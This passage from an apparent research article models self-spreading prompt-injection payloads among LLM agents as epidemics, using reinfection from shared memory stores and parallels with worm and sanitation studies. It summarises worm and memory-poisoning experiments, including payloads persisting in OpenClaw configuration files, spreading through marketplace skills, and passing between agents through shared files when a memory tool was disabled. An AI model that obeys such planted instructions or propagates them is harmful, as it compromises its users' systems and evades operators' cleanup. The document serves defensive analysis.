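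Tien and Earn also derived limits for R0 when the split of transmission between the routes is unknown. In the illustration, with the growth rate and both lifetimes known, R0 lies between 1.003 and 2.25. To narrow this range, the engineer would have to measure how many infections come from the store. The distinction between routes matters much less when entries disappear quickly. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to reproduction numbers, explains that treating transmission through the environment as direct contact works well when the environment changes fast but may fail when pathogens persist there.

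Long-lived entries also delay the end of an outbreak. Suppose there are the same 25 infected agents and 900 poisoned entries when the engineers cut their cleaning time from 2 hours to 30 minutes. R0 falls to 0.5, well below the threshold, but the number of poisoned entries takes a little over a year to fall below one on average, because the entries disappear slowly and still cause a few new ones. The decline is longer partly because the equations remove entries at random ages. If the software deleted each entry at exactly 30 days, R0 would be the same but the decline would take roughly five months.

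Chance also affects the start of an outbreak. If infections, writes and removals happen at random at the invented rates, an outbreak that starts from one infected agent dies out about 94% of the time, usually because an engineer cleans the agent before it writes anything harmful. An outbreak that starts from a single poisoned entry dies out only about 48% of the time. In the SIS model without a store, an outbreak with an R0 of 2 that starts from one infected agent would die out 50% of the time. A company could therefore see many agents infected without a lasting outbreak and still be vulnerable to a single poisoned entry.

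### Treating only the agents or only the store

R0 doesn't directly show how much control is needed when engineers can act on only one part of the system. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, introduced another threshold quantity for this, now known as the type reproduction number. It is the number of new infections of the controlled type that arise from one infected member of that type, including those that pass through other types on the way. According to van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, an infection with type reproduction number T dies out if control prevents at least 1 − 1/T of that type's contribution. In practice engineers should aim for more, because preventing exactly that fraction only brings the outbreak to the threshold.

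For agents, T is 2.0 in the illustration, the same as R0, because R0 is already measured from agent to agent, with entries as an intermediate step. Control has to prevent half of the transmission from infected agents, which can be done by shortening the average infection from two hours to one.

For the store, T is the number of new poisoned entries that result from one poisoned entry. One entry infects 18 agents. Onward infection through messages multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 0.2), giving 22.5 infected agents. Each writes 0.1 poisoned entries, so T is 2.25. Ending the outbreak requires reducing T by 1 − 1/2.25, or about 56%, which means cutting the average life of an entry from 30 days to about 13.

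The general formula for the store, without copying, is

T = abN/(ξ(γ − β)).

Treating the store alone makes sense only if γ is larger than β. Otherwise direct contact between agents sustains the outbreak. Suppose the engineers in the illustration needed 12 hours to clean an agent instead of two. Each infected agent would then infect 1.2 others by message, and about one agent in six would stay infected even if every poisoned entry disappeared the moment an agent wrote it. Similarly, cleaning only the agents fails when entries copy themselves at least as fast as they disappear.

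Roberts and Heesterbeek point out that their method can also identify which types of host form a reservoir, which R0 alone can't do. For agents, the test is whether the outbreak would continue if they stopped contributing to it. If ρ is at least ξ, the outbreak would continue, and the store is a reservoir in the strict sense used by Haydon and colleagues. In the illustration, neither the store nor the agents can maintain the payload alone, so together they form the strict reservoir.

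Medical researchers disagree about how much it helps to decontaminate the surroundings of patients or animals. *effectiveness of environmental decontamination as an infection control measure* (2012) notes that some studies report clear benefits while others find that contaminated surroundings play only a minor part. The formula suggests one way both could be right, since decontamination can end an outbreak that depends on the environment but does little against one that spreads mostly by contact.

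Engineers who can shorten both the cleaning time and the entry life don't need to reach either limit. In the illustration, an average cleaning time of 80 minutes and an average entry life of 20 days bring R0 to about 0.93, though neither change would be enough alone. These thresholds don't determine which of the two to address first, because that depends on timing and cost.

### Splitting a store

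The store's part of R0 grows with N, the number of agents that can read an entry, so the company can lower R0 by giving each team its own store, without cleaning faster or deleting anything sooner. With five stores of ten agents each, an entry infects 3.6 agents instead of 18. The store's part falls from 1.8 to 0.36, and R0 falls to 0.56. Messages can still carry the payload between teams, but not often enough to sustain the outbreak. Three equal stores would also be enough, with an R0 of 0.8, but two would leave R0 at 1.1.

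The stores have to stay separate. In the model by Paré and colleagues, contamination leaves one resource as it flows into another, as when water runs from one reservoir to the next. A synchronised database is worse, because copying a note into another store leaves the original in place. If a nightly job copied every new note into all five stores, each poisoned entry would soon have 50 possible readers again, and R0 would be back near 2.

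A stronger reason to doubt the 0.56 is that it assumes b stays the same after the split. Many retrieval systems return a fixed number of notes, say the five closest matches, however many the store holds. A store with a fifth as many notes might then return each one up to five times as often. In the worst case, b rises to 0.0025 and the benefit disappears. A system that returns only notes above a fixed level of similarity wouldn't have this problem.

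The gain from splitting the store also depends on how often agents retrieved other teams' notes. If the billing team's searches almost never returned the technical team's notes, splitting the store changes little. Splitting helps most when agents often retrieve other teams' notes, but that is also when they lose the largest amount of useful information. A company could check this in its search logs before splitting the store.

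### Even mixing and competition between entries

The formula for R0 treats all agents alike and assumes each is equally likely to retrieve any entry. In practice, an agent that does more work is likely to read and write more notes. If ten of the 50 agents handle five times as many tickets as the others, and read and write proportionally more, the busy agents are more likely to be infected and write more once they are. Even with the same averages as before, R0 rises from 2 to about 3.3, which a calculation using only averages would miss. The average cleaning time then has to fall below 36 minutes, instead of an hour, to end the outbreak.

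The rates also change over time, for instance between busy weekdays and quiet weekends. *Discrete-time Layered-network Epidemics Model with Time-varying Transition Rates and Multiple Resources* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends some of the results on eradication and lasting infection to changing rates. Its model uses discrete time steps, which suits infections logged hourly or daily. However, the steps must be short compared with the time infection and cleaning take, so a daily step would be far too long for agents that get infected and cleaned within two hours.

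The term bE also means that poisoned entries don't compete for retrieval, so doubling their number always doubles the rate at which they cause infections. *Modelling cholera in periodic environments* notes that Tien and Earn's model also has no saturation effect. This can't be right for a database with many poisoned entries. If a search returns five notes, the 900th poisoned entry mostly takes the place of other poisoned entries.

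Competition among poisoned entries does not change the threshold, because there are few of them near it. But it can greatly lower the lasting level. Suppose crowding halves the effect of each poisoned entry once the store holds 100 of them, and reduces it further as more arrive. R0 is still 2, but the outbreak settles at about 3 infected agents and 108 poisoned entries instead of 25 and 900. The lasting level in the illustration is therefore much less reliable than the required cleaning rate.

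Clean entries compete for retrieval too, which affects the threshold. A poisoned note in a store of a hundred notes will turn up in more searches than the same note among a million. An engineer who measures b in a small test store could therefore overestimate R0 for the real one. But a million other notes may make little difference if the poisoned note concerns a common problem and closely matches most tickets.

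Entries could also reinforce each other. An agent that finds the same instruction in three of five notes might be more likely to follow it than one that finds it once. In that case, an R0 below 1 no longer guarantees that every outbreak dies out. Van den Driessche warns that in some more complicated disease models, an infection that is already common can persist below the threshold, although a single case would die out. If agents behave this way, a cleaning rate that would have stopped the outbreak on its first day may be too low once the store holds hundreds of copies.

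## What experiments on language-model agents say about the rates

Researchers have measured parts of these rates but seldom a whole rate. A typical experiment measures the chance that an agent takes up a payload when it encounters one. To convert that chance into infections per hour, an engineer also needs to know how often such encounters happen, which depends on the company's own agents. Most experiments also put the payload in a single agent's memory, so they provide more evidence about β than about the effect of a shared store.

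### Early outbreaks in private memories

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text. In each round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question, and the receiver added the image to its own album. The payload was an image that made agents produce a particular harmful sentence. Each album had a fixed length and dropped its oldest image when full, which is how agents recovered.

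Let c be the infected share, p the chance that an infected sender infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infected share then changes as

dc/dt = pc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The 2 is there because only half the agents send in any round. This is the SIS equation with β equal to p/2, so R0 is p/(2γ) and the infection dies out if p is at most 2γ. Gu and colleagues, who write β for p, offer this threshold as a test that any defence would have to pass, and leave open how to build one that does.

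In their largest run, Gu and colleagues put the image in 1,024 albums at the start, and almost all of the million agents showed the harmful behaviour after 27 to 31 rounds. They also varied the album length in groups of 256 agents. With one version of the image, 54% of agents showed the behaviour at round 16 when albums held two images, 88% when they held six and 78% when they held ten. Short albums slow the spread because agents recover sooner. Gu and colleagues attribute the lower figure for ten to competition from harmless images, which made agents choose the harmful one less often.

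The shortest albums also show that the equation can underestimate infection. An agent receives an image every second round on average, so an album of two should lose the payload after about four rounds. With that recovery time, the equation gives a lasting infected share of 50% even when p is at its maximum of 1. In the simulation, the share passed 90% at around round 23, probably because infected agents kept receiving the image from each other and each new copy restarted the wait. Recovery therefore slowed as infection became common, whereas the equation holds the recovery rate γ constant. A full reset avoids this problem because it removes every copy at once, but a message board that shows only its latest posts might have it if infected agents keep reposting.

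*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) used text instead of images. It simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs and kept private memories. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency. A payload given the top importance score, and so more likely to be retrieved, reached every agent in about 5 turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. With its ordinary score of about 2 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the infection died out after three turns.

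The same paper also reports a separate test in which agents worked one after another on a single task. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when all of them saw the full history. With a shared history, a payload can reach the next agent even if the current one ignores it, because the next agent also reads the original message. Labelling messages with the name of the agent that wrote them reduced attack success by only 5%, but combining the labels with a second kind of marking stopped every attack in the test.

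The Morris II worm, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described in March 2024, came closer to the case of a database because it spread between email assistants through the text they retrieved. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast it with their own work, saying that its transmission ends once the retrieved text changes. That may understate how long the worm could last. If the poisoned email stays in the database, a later message on a similar subject could bring it back and restart transmission.

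### What AgentWorm measured

AgentWorm tested an attack on real software rather than in simulated towns. The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations, unmodified on a closed test network. Each OpenClaw agent has a configuration file that the software loads at the start of every session. The payload got into that file through a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace (a "skill"), or a direct message from an infected agent.

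Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of the three routes, three harmful tasks and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success if the payload entered the configuration file, the agent carried out the harmful task after a restart, and the agent then passed the payload on while answering a routine message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

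The 63% figure is probably too low for estimating β. An agent that refuses the harmful task but still forwards the payload counts as a failed attack, even though it spreads the infection as well as any other. Agents passed the payload on in about 73% of trials, averaged over the five models. The 63% figure also depends on what counts as one contact. Each trial allowed three attempts of up to eight conversational turns, and the average success rate after the first attempt was only 46%.

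For the other component of β, the number of contacts, Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent meets five others per "interaction cycle", but they do not say how long a cycle takes. They also warn that real channels carry other traffic and have human readers who might step in, so infection would probably be slower outside the test network.

The results on persistence are clearer. In each of 90 further trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times, and the payload was still in the configuration file every time. The true chance of losing it over five restarts is therefore probably below about 3%, so restarting an agent adds almost nothing to γ unless the engineer also restores the file. The agents did not always obey the stored text, though. They carried out the harmful task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

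A third set of trials followed the payload from agent to agent for up to five steps. Each route had 30 chains.

| How the payload travelled | Mean chain length | Success at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on in the marketplace | 4.8 | 96% |
| Fixed web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Agents rewrote it in messages | 3.0 | 74% |

When agents rewrote the payload, its instructions became vaguer at each step. The add-on and the web page did not change, so the fifth agent read the same text as the first. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found a similar loss when assistants had to reproduce the payload themselves. A fixed copy in a shared place makes infection more reliable as well as longer-lasting. Using a single β for all routes would hide the difference in reliability.

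The web page and the marketplace would both remain after every agent was cleaned, so they meet the survival condition for a reservoir. But the experiment can't show whether they would reinfect the cleaned agents, because the installations shared no files and the researchers reset the whole environment before every trial.

### Whether cleaning alone could stop AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project an epidemic among 40,000 agents. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles between 95% and 97%, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles between 37% and 58%. They conclude that cleaning more often cannot prevent a widespread outbreak by itself, and that only changes to the architecture can.

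The projection uses an SIS model, so it has to have a cleaning rate at which the infection dies out. Let k be the number of contacts per cycle, s the success rate per contact and g the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. The paper converts these into continuous rates, ln(1 + ks) for infection and −ln(1 − g) for cleaning. The infection dies out if the second is larger, which happens when

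g > ks/(1 + ks).

This is because an infected agent among clean ones becomes 1 + ks infected agents on average in one cycle, counting itself. Cleaning has to leave fewer than one of them infected, on average.

With five contacts per cycle, the threshold is 67% for Kimi-K2.5, where s is 0.40, and 81% for Minimax-M2.5, where s is 0.84. Cleaning half of the infected agents fails because half is below both thresholds. In one case in the paper's graphs, with one contact per cycle and s at 0.63, the threshold is 39%, and the infection dies out when operators clean half. Using the rate at which agents passed the payload on, instead of the overall success rate, raises the range for five contacts to 73–83%.

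Whether operators could clean that fast depends on the length of a cycle. To meet the thresholds of 67% for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5, the average infection has to last less than 0.9 and 0.6 of a cycle, respectively. That gives operators about 22 and 15 hours if a cycle is a day, or nine and six minutes if a cycle is ten minutes. The time is counted from infection, not from discovery.

The model includes only agents, so it leaves out a better reason to doubt cleaning, which is that a malicious add-on left in the marketplace can keep infecting them. Suppose, for illustration, that such an add-on infects one clean agent in 1,000 per cycle. With Minimax-M2.5 and 90% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the original model predicts that the outbreak ends. With the add-on, about 60 of the 40,000 agents are infected at any time until someone removes the add-on. If infected agents can also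 publish new add-ons, the store equations from earlier apply and the required cleaning rate rises.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences, starting with security instructions of the kind that OpenClaw users share. The attack's success rate fell from an average of 65% across the four models in these tests to 55% with general advice to be careful, 53% with a rule to treat outside text as data, and 37% with a rule that protected the configuration files by name. At five contacts per cycle, the strictest instructions would lower the share of infected agents that must be cleaned from about 76% to 65%.

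Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the harmful task every time, but the payload still entered the configuration file in 75% of trials and agents passed it on in 70%. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would have seen none and might have thought the outbreak was over.

Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated container that the software discards after the session, stopped all three stages in every trial. The sandbox works much like frequent cleaning, though the paper presents it as an alternative. The agent can still change its copy of the configuration file, but the change is lost when the session ends. In the model, this makes γ very large without anyone having to detect the infection. Discarding the sandbox wouldn't remove a note that the agent had already saved to a shared database through a permitted tool.

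The researchers found 82 readable configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Public files may not represent private installations, and only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments. In those deployments, the infections that AgentWorm describes would last until someone restored the file by hand.

### How often infected agents write to a store

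*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures for how often agents write a payload to memory, although each agent tested had its own memory rather than a shared one. The agents, which ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, browsed the web and saved what they learned. In one set-up, each agent had a database of 3,000 entries and went through 300 tasks that led it to an attacker's page. By the end, the database held about 240 copies of the payload, or 0.8 per task, compared with about 100 copies for simpler attacks.

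The agents met the attacker's page in every task, so the copies came from repeated exposure, not from one infection that continued by itself. A rate of 0.8 per task would therefore give *a* only if infected agents kept saving the payload during ordinary work. Even so, the result suggests the invented value in the 50-agent illustration, one poisoned entry per 20 hours of infection, may be too low for agents that save something after every task.

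An attack's success depends heavily on how the software processes a memory before saving it. Agents that saved the raw history of their work carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds. The figure was about 12% when they saved a reflection on the work instead, and 3% to 15% when they saved condensed lessons. Summarising removed the payload most of the time, which lowers *a*. But an entry that survives summarising may be harder to find, since *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports summaries that pass a toxicity filter and still steer later agents.

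Agents may also write to places that nobody is monitoring. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents a harmful goal, which the agents could save for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the memory tool was disabled, some agents passed the goal on through shared files. Counting only writes made through the memory tool would have put *a* at zero for those agents.

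### How often clean agents become infected by reading

The second part of b, acting on a poisoned entry after retrieving it, is better known than the first, retrieving it. *MemSecBench* (2026) tracked harmful memories through 24 combinations of memory software, agent software and model. On average, the memory stored 84% of them, the agent recalled 76%, 54% influenced its decisions, and 50% led to the intended harm. If each figure counts only the cases that passed the step before, agents acted on about 70% of the harmful memories they recalled.

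The rates given earlier from *Share-Borne AI Virus* and from Wu and colleagues' test with unfinished tasks are broadly similar. The experiments differ too much in design to combine their rates, and an agent that acts on a text does not necessarily pass it on. Still, it would be rash to assume that agents ignore most of the poisoned entries they read.

Much less is known about how often agents retrieve such entries in ordinary work, and b is very sensitive to this. In the 50-agent illustration, b is 0.0005 per hour. If agents acted on 70% of the poisoned entries they read, a given agent would retrieve a given entry about once every 1,400 hours. If the entry concerned a more common problem and each agent retrieved it once a week, b would be about eight times higher and R0 would be about 15 instead of 2.

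Retrieval was uneven in *Zombie Agents*. The payload made up 7% or 8% of the database, but when the software retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 carried it. An engineer who estimated b from the average note would therefore have made it about six times too low. The attack was designed for broad retrieval, and a payload that an agent copied into a note on a narrow subject might come up less often than average.

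Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded less often when they adapted it to Hermes Agent, another open-source platform. It worked in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. Hermes at first shows an agent only a short description of each add-on and loads the full text when a conversation needs it. It also scans add-ons before installing them. Either feature could have lowered the success rate, and the test does not separate their effects.

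### How long entries last and how they multiply

*Zombie Agents* also tracked the payload over time. Some of its agents had a sliding-window memory, which keeps only the most recent text. Simpler attacks disappeared once enough new text had come in, but the main payload was still there in all of the 20 or so later rounds because the agent kept returning to the attacker's web page and saving the text again. The web page was therefore the lasting store, and the window refilled from it. If the company had blocked the page, the window would probably have dropped the payload.

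Nothing removed old entries from the retrieval database, so the roughly 240 copies stayed. Yang and colleagues observed only about 20 rounds after the exposure ended, too few to estimate an average lifetime. The missing estimate matters little to an engineer, because in most stores ξ depends on the company's own expiry and deletion rules, and a value from someone else's database would not apply.

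Deletion by hand is less predictable, because somebody has to find the entries first. In *MemSecBench*, repair attempts removed the harmful memory and kept the harmless ones in only 56% of cases, and the more common failure was damage to harmless memories. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the zero scored by doing nothing, while records of where each entry came from helped most. An engineer who relies on content detectors should probably set ξ barely above the ordinary expiry rate.

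The copying rate ρ has the least evidence. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that read its own store and kept adding records to it, with no deletions and no attacker. The store reached 99% false records, and the agent wrote all the false ones after the first step. This shows that bad text can multiply through honest use. But because an agent did the copying, the growth combines reading and writing and does not give a value for ρ.

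### Estimating the rates from logs

A company can measure most of these rates on its own agents by counting each type of event in the logs and dividing by the time during which it could have happened.

| Rate | Events to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| β | Infections that followed a message from an infected agent | Infected-agent hours × share of agents that were clean |
| a | Poisoned entries that infected agents wrote | Infected-agent hours |
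| b | Infections that followed retrieval of a poisoned entry | Clean-agent hours × number of poisoned entries |
| γ | Completed cleanings | Infected-agent hours |
| ξ | Poisoned entries that expired or that someone deleted | Hours that poisoned entries spent in the store |
| ρ | Copies that software made inside the store | Hours that poisoned entries spent in the store |

"Infected-agent hours" means the total time that agents spent infected, so two agents infected for three hours each add up to six infected-agent hours. To calculate the figures, the engineer needs to know which entries each session retrieved, which agent wrote each entry, and when each reset and deletion happened. Many logs record that a search happened but not what it returned, in which case the engineer can't calculate b until someone changes the logging.

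Dividing the number of deletions by the total time entries have spent in the store avoids the common mistake of estimating lifetimes from deleted entries alone. Suppose 100 poisoned entries went into the store 30 days ago. Engineers have deleted ten of them, at an average age of five days, and the other 90 are still there. Averaging over the deleted entries gives a lifetime of five days. But the 100 entries have spent a total of 2,750 days in the store with only ten deletions, so the estimated lifetime is 275 days.

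The same mistake can make cleaning look faster than it is, because a list of cleaned agents leaves out infected agents that nobody has found. Such a list also tends to measure cleaning time from the alert rather than from the infection. Engineers can correct for this by checking a random sample of agents for the payload, whether or not they have misbehaved, since some agents in both *Agent Smith* and *AgentWorm* spread the payload without doing the harm.

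Attributing each infection to a source is harder. If an agent read a poisoned entry and a message from an infected agent in the same hour, the engineer can't tell from the log which one infected it. But when an agent that receives no messages from other agents becomes infected after a retrieval, the infection almost certainly came from the store. The engineer can estimate b from these agents, use it to predict how many infections the store caused among the rest, and attribute the remaining infections to messages between agents.

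Small numbers are a bigger problem early in an outbreak. Suppose engineers in the 50-agent illustration have cleaned 20 infected agents. Together, those agents spent 40 hours infected and wrote two poisoned entries. The estimate of *a* is 2/40, or 0.05 per hour, which matches the true rate. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.18. Even if the engineers knew every other rate, R0 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.7, so they couldn't tell whether their current cleaning would end the outbreak.

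The engineer can narrow that range better by measuring each step of reinfection separately than by waiting for more infections. Ordinary traffic in a busy company includes thousands of saves and retrievals a week, enough to measure how often agents save notes and how often they retrieve a note on a given subject. The engineer can then test copies of the agents on an isolated network to estimate the chance that an infected agent's note carries the payload and the chance that an agent that reads the note becomes infected. A hundred trials would put either chance within about ten percentage points.

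### The missing experiment

None of these studies cleaned a group of agents, left their shared store contaminated and counted how many agents became infected again. Somebody may have done this, perhaps in a company's unpublished work. Among the closest published tests, the one in *memorywire* cleaned the store before scoring whether poisoned entries came back, *AgentWorm* reset everything between trials, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* never cleaned its assistants.

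The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could set up groups of 20 agents on an isolated network, each group with one shared store and no messaging, and let a harmless test payload spread until the store contained it. They would then replace every agent with a fresh copy, check that no private file held the payload, and assign the groups at random to three conditions:

1. The store stays as it is, and agents can read and write.
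2. The store stays as it is, but agents can only read.
3. The researchers restore the store from a copy made before the outbreak.

In the read-only groups, the number of poisoned entries stays fixed, so the count of infections gives *b* directly. The groups that can also write show how much reinfected agents add to the store, which gives *a*. Infections in the restored groups would mean the cleaning had missed something or the test for infection gives false alarms. The researchers could then repeat the first condition with cleaning times above and below the calculated threshold and see whether outbreaks end when the model predicts. They should compare whole groups rather than single agents, because one infection in a group makes the next more likely.

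At the illustration's value of b, 20 agents and ten poisoned entries would produce one infection every ten hours if the researchers replaced each infected agent at once. Ten such groups running for 30 hours would yield about 30 infections, enough to estimate b to within roughly a third. If they produced none, b would probably be below 0.00005 per hour. R0 in the illustration would then be under 0.4, and engineers who took two hours to clean each agent would not need to clean the store.

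## What happened when people were treated and their environment was not

Public-health programmes have run something close to the missing experiment many times, with people instead of agents. They give drugs to a whole community, leave its soil or water untreated, and measure how much infection returns. Under the store equations, infection returns unless treatment is fast enough relative to how long the environment stays infectious. The results mostly fit this prediction, though few of the studies can separate the environment's effect from other causes.

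### Worms that return from the soil

Soil-transmitted worms, most commonly roundworm, whipworm and hookworm, infect more than a billion people. The adults live in the gut, and their eggs leave the body in faeces and mature in warm, moist soil. People swallow roundworm and whipworm eggs with contaminated food, while hookworm larvae enter through the skin, for instance when someone walks barefoot. Every infection passes through the soil, so the rate of direct infection, β, is zero. Drugs kill the worms but leave no immunity, so treated people are immediately susceptible again, as in the SIS model.

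*Soil-Transmitted Helminth Reinfection after Drug Treatment* (Jia, Melville and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 51 studies from 26 countries. Twenty-four of the studies had infection data for the same population before and after treatment. The table gives the share of people infected after treatment as a percentage of the share infected before it.

| Time since treatment | Roundworm | Whipworm | Hookworm |
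|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 36% | 30% |
| 6 months | 68% | 67% | 55% |
| 12 months | 94% | 82% | 57% |

These percentages compare how common infection was after treatment with how common it was before, and are not the percentages of children who caught worms again. If half the children in a village had roundworm before treatment, 94% means that 47% of the village's children had it a year later. The three-month figures for whipworm and hookworm come from one study each, and results varied widely between studies at every interval.

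Some apparent reinfections are infections that treatment failed to cure. In two of the four whipworm studies at six months, the drugs cured only 30% to 40% of infected people. Excluding those two studies lowers the six-month figure from 67% to 54%. Trials that follow individual children avoid part of this problem. In Peru, *Efficacy of Single-Dose Albendazole and Albendazole Plus Ivermectin for Soil-Transmitted Helminth Infection* reports that, by day 90, roundworm had returned in 19 of 102 children who had tested clear, and whipworm in 14 of 34. *Efficacy and reinfection with soil-transmitted helminths 18-weeks post-treatment* reports whipworm in 42 of 113 children after 18 weeks, all with light infections. Tests can miss light infections, so a few of these children may never have been clear.

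Children who had roundworm before treatment were also about twice as likely as other children to have it afterwards. The drugs don't change where a child plays or what the family eats. Resetting an agent doesn't change its job either, so if its tickets led it to a poisoned note before, it will probably retrieve that note again.

Infection doesn't rebound everywhere. In the delta region of Myanmar, *Soil-transmitted helminth reinfection four and six months after mass drug administration* found that the share of people with any of the worms fell from 28% to 19% after mass treatment and had not risen significantly by the next survey, six months later. At the start, only 6% had roundworm and 10% had hookworm. Jia and colleagues left out populations where fewer than 10% were infected and doubt that their estimates apply there, so the table describes places where worms spread well.

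The rebound confirms that treating people once doesn't end transmission, but it is weaker evidence of how long the soil stays infectious. If roundworm eggs survive for ten weeks on average, about 29% of those in the soil on treatment day are still alive three months later, and fewer than 1% after a year. Most infections late in the year must then come from newer eggs, shed by people whom the treatment missed or who had caught worms again. Soil and people together sustain the infection, as expiring notes and infected agents do in the 50-agent illustration.

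### Repeated treatment in a model with soil

A single round of treatment is a weak test of cleaning, because an engineer would clean repeatedly. Truscott, Hollingsworth and Anderson (2014), in *Modeling the Interruption of the Transmission of Soil-Transmitted Helminths*, modelled programmes that treat schoolchildren repeatedly. Their model tracks the average number of worms in children, the average number in everyone else, and the infectious material in the soil that both groups share. Worms live for a year on average and eggs for about ten weeks. Each round removes 80% of the worms in children, because about 85% of children are at school to take the drug and it kills about 95% of the worms in those who take it.

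A simplified version shows why egg survival matters. Suppose the programme treats everyone, and worms neither crowd each other nor need mates. Let M be the average number of worms per person, σ the rate at which worms die, and ξ the rate at which eggs die, as for entries in a store. L is the contamination of the soil, measured as the number of worms per person that it would eventually produce if it stayed constant. Between treatments,

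dM/dt = σ(L − M)

dL/dt = ξ(R0M − L).

Each treatment removes a fixed share of M and leaves L alone. With annual treatment and worms that live for a year, the equations give the share of worms that each round has to remove for the infection to die out:

| R0 | Eggs die almost at once | Eggs outlast many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | 41% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | No share is enough |

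In the last case, people pick up so many new worms from the soil during the year that even a perfect drug fails. Averaged over the year, they carry 37% as many worms as they would without treatment, and at an R0 of 3 those worms shed more eggs than the soil loses. Truscott and colleagues found that when eggs live ten weeks, the results are much closer to the right-hand column than the left. A company that restarts all its agents every few hours while poisoned entries last 30 days also belongs in the right-hand column. Agents have time between restarts to read old entries and write new ones, however thorough each restart is.

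In the full model, worms in adults also go untreated. With the worms' need for mates left out of the model, the infection died out only when R0 was around 1.5 and nearly every child received effective treatment. Including that need made elimination much easier, because a female worm produces fertile eggs only if a male lives in the same person, and many females have no partner once people carry fewer than about two worms each. With an R0 of 2, ten annual rounds of treatment then reduced the worms so far that they didn't recover afterward. Published estimates of R0 mostly run from 1.5 to 2.5, so treatment might eliminate the worms in some communities but not in others.

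The need for mates also affects how best to spread treatment over the year. One round a year at 80% ended transmission in 10 years, while two rounds a year at 40% took 15, because only the larger round made mates scarce. The advantage of larger, less frequent rounds doesn't carry over to agents, since a poisoned entry needs no mate, so the version without mates is the better guide to a shared store.

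Repeated treatment reduced worm infections, but they rose again after it stopped. In one study in the review by Jia and colleagues, people were treated every three months for a year, and three months after the last dose roundworm was back to 47% of its original level. *Impact of Six Rounds of Mass Drug Administration on Brugian Filariasis* followed an Indonesian village through six rounds. Roundworm fell from 34% of villagers before the programme to 18% at its lowest, but had risen to 45% by 34 months after the last round. Hookworm fell from 28% to 0.7% and had returned only to 7%.

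Differences in how long the eggs and larvae survive could explain part of that difference. Hookworm larvae live for three or four weeks in good conditions, and roundworm eggs last considerably longer, so under the model treatment should work better against hookworm. But the two worms also differ in how they infect people and how well the drugs kill them, and this evidence comes from one village.

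### Why cleaning up the environment often achieved little

Large trials of water, sanitation and hygiene measures have often found less benefit than researchers expected, although cleaning the environment should help a great deal if it keeps reinfecting people. In the Bangladesh trial that Brouwer and colleagues modelled, researchers divided 720 groups of family compounds among a control arm and six others, which tested chlorinated water, better latrines, handwashing with soap and food supplements, separately or combined. Families who received only chlorinated water had about as much diarrhoea as the control group. The other arms had less, but families who received everything did about as well as families who received only latrines or only soap.

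Brouwer and colleagues think several factors probably combine to produce weak results in such trials. For example, families may not use the measures consistently, the measures may barely improve on what families already had, or coverage may be too low. They estimate that the trial in Bangladesh enrolled only about 7% of the people who shared each local environment, so the enrolled families still lived in surroundings that the other 93% contaminated. Low coverage reduces the benefit of latrines most, because latrines mainly protect other people by keeping one family's pathogens out of everyone's water.

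The measures may also have left too many routes open, since diarrhoea spreads in several ways. On the central estimates given earlier, water contributes 0.42 to an R0 of 1.10. Giving a few families perfectly clean water therefore removes 38% of their exposure, and chlorine that blocks half the pathogens in the water removes 19%. A small trial could easily miss an effect of that size, even though perfectly clean water for everyone would lower R0 to 0.68 and the infection would die out.

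The trial can't confirm this hypothesis, though. The data fit heavy transmission through water and poor chlorination about as well as light transmission through water and excellent chlorination, and estimates of chlorine's protection range from almost none to almost complete. If water matters little in these villages, extending the programme to everyone would also have little effect. Brouwer and colleagues plan to use the model to simulate wider coverage, but only a trial that reached most of a community could settle the question.

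A company could easily repeat the trial's problem by purging one team's notes as a test while the team's agents keep reading four other contaminated stores. Infections in that team might fall by only a fifth, and the company might wrongly conclude that stores don't matter. The test also needs a comparison group. In Bangladesh, diarrhoea became less common even in the control arm, so comparing rates before and after the programme would have overstated its effect.

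### A randomised trial of hospital rooms

A hospital room is a smaller reservoir, and a hospital can treat all of it between patients. Some resistant bacteria survive on surfaces for days, and *Clostridium difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea, survives for months. *Enhanced terminal room disinfection and acquisition and infection caused by multidrug-resistant organisms* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the BETR Disinfection trial, which tested whether better cleaning protects the next patient. Nine US hospitals each used four cleaning methods, for seven months each and in random order, in rooms that a patient with one of four target organisms had just left.

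| Cleaning method | Patients analysed | New cases per 10,000 days in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disinfectant | 4,916 | 51.3 |
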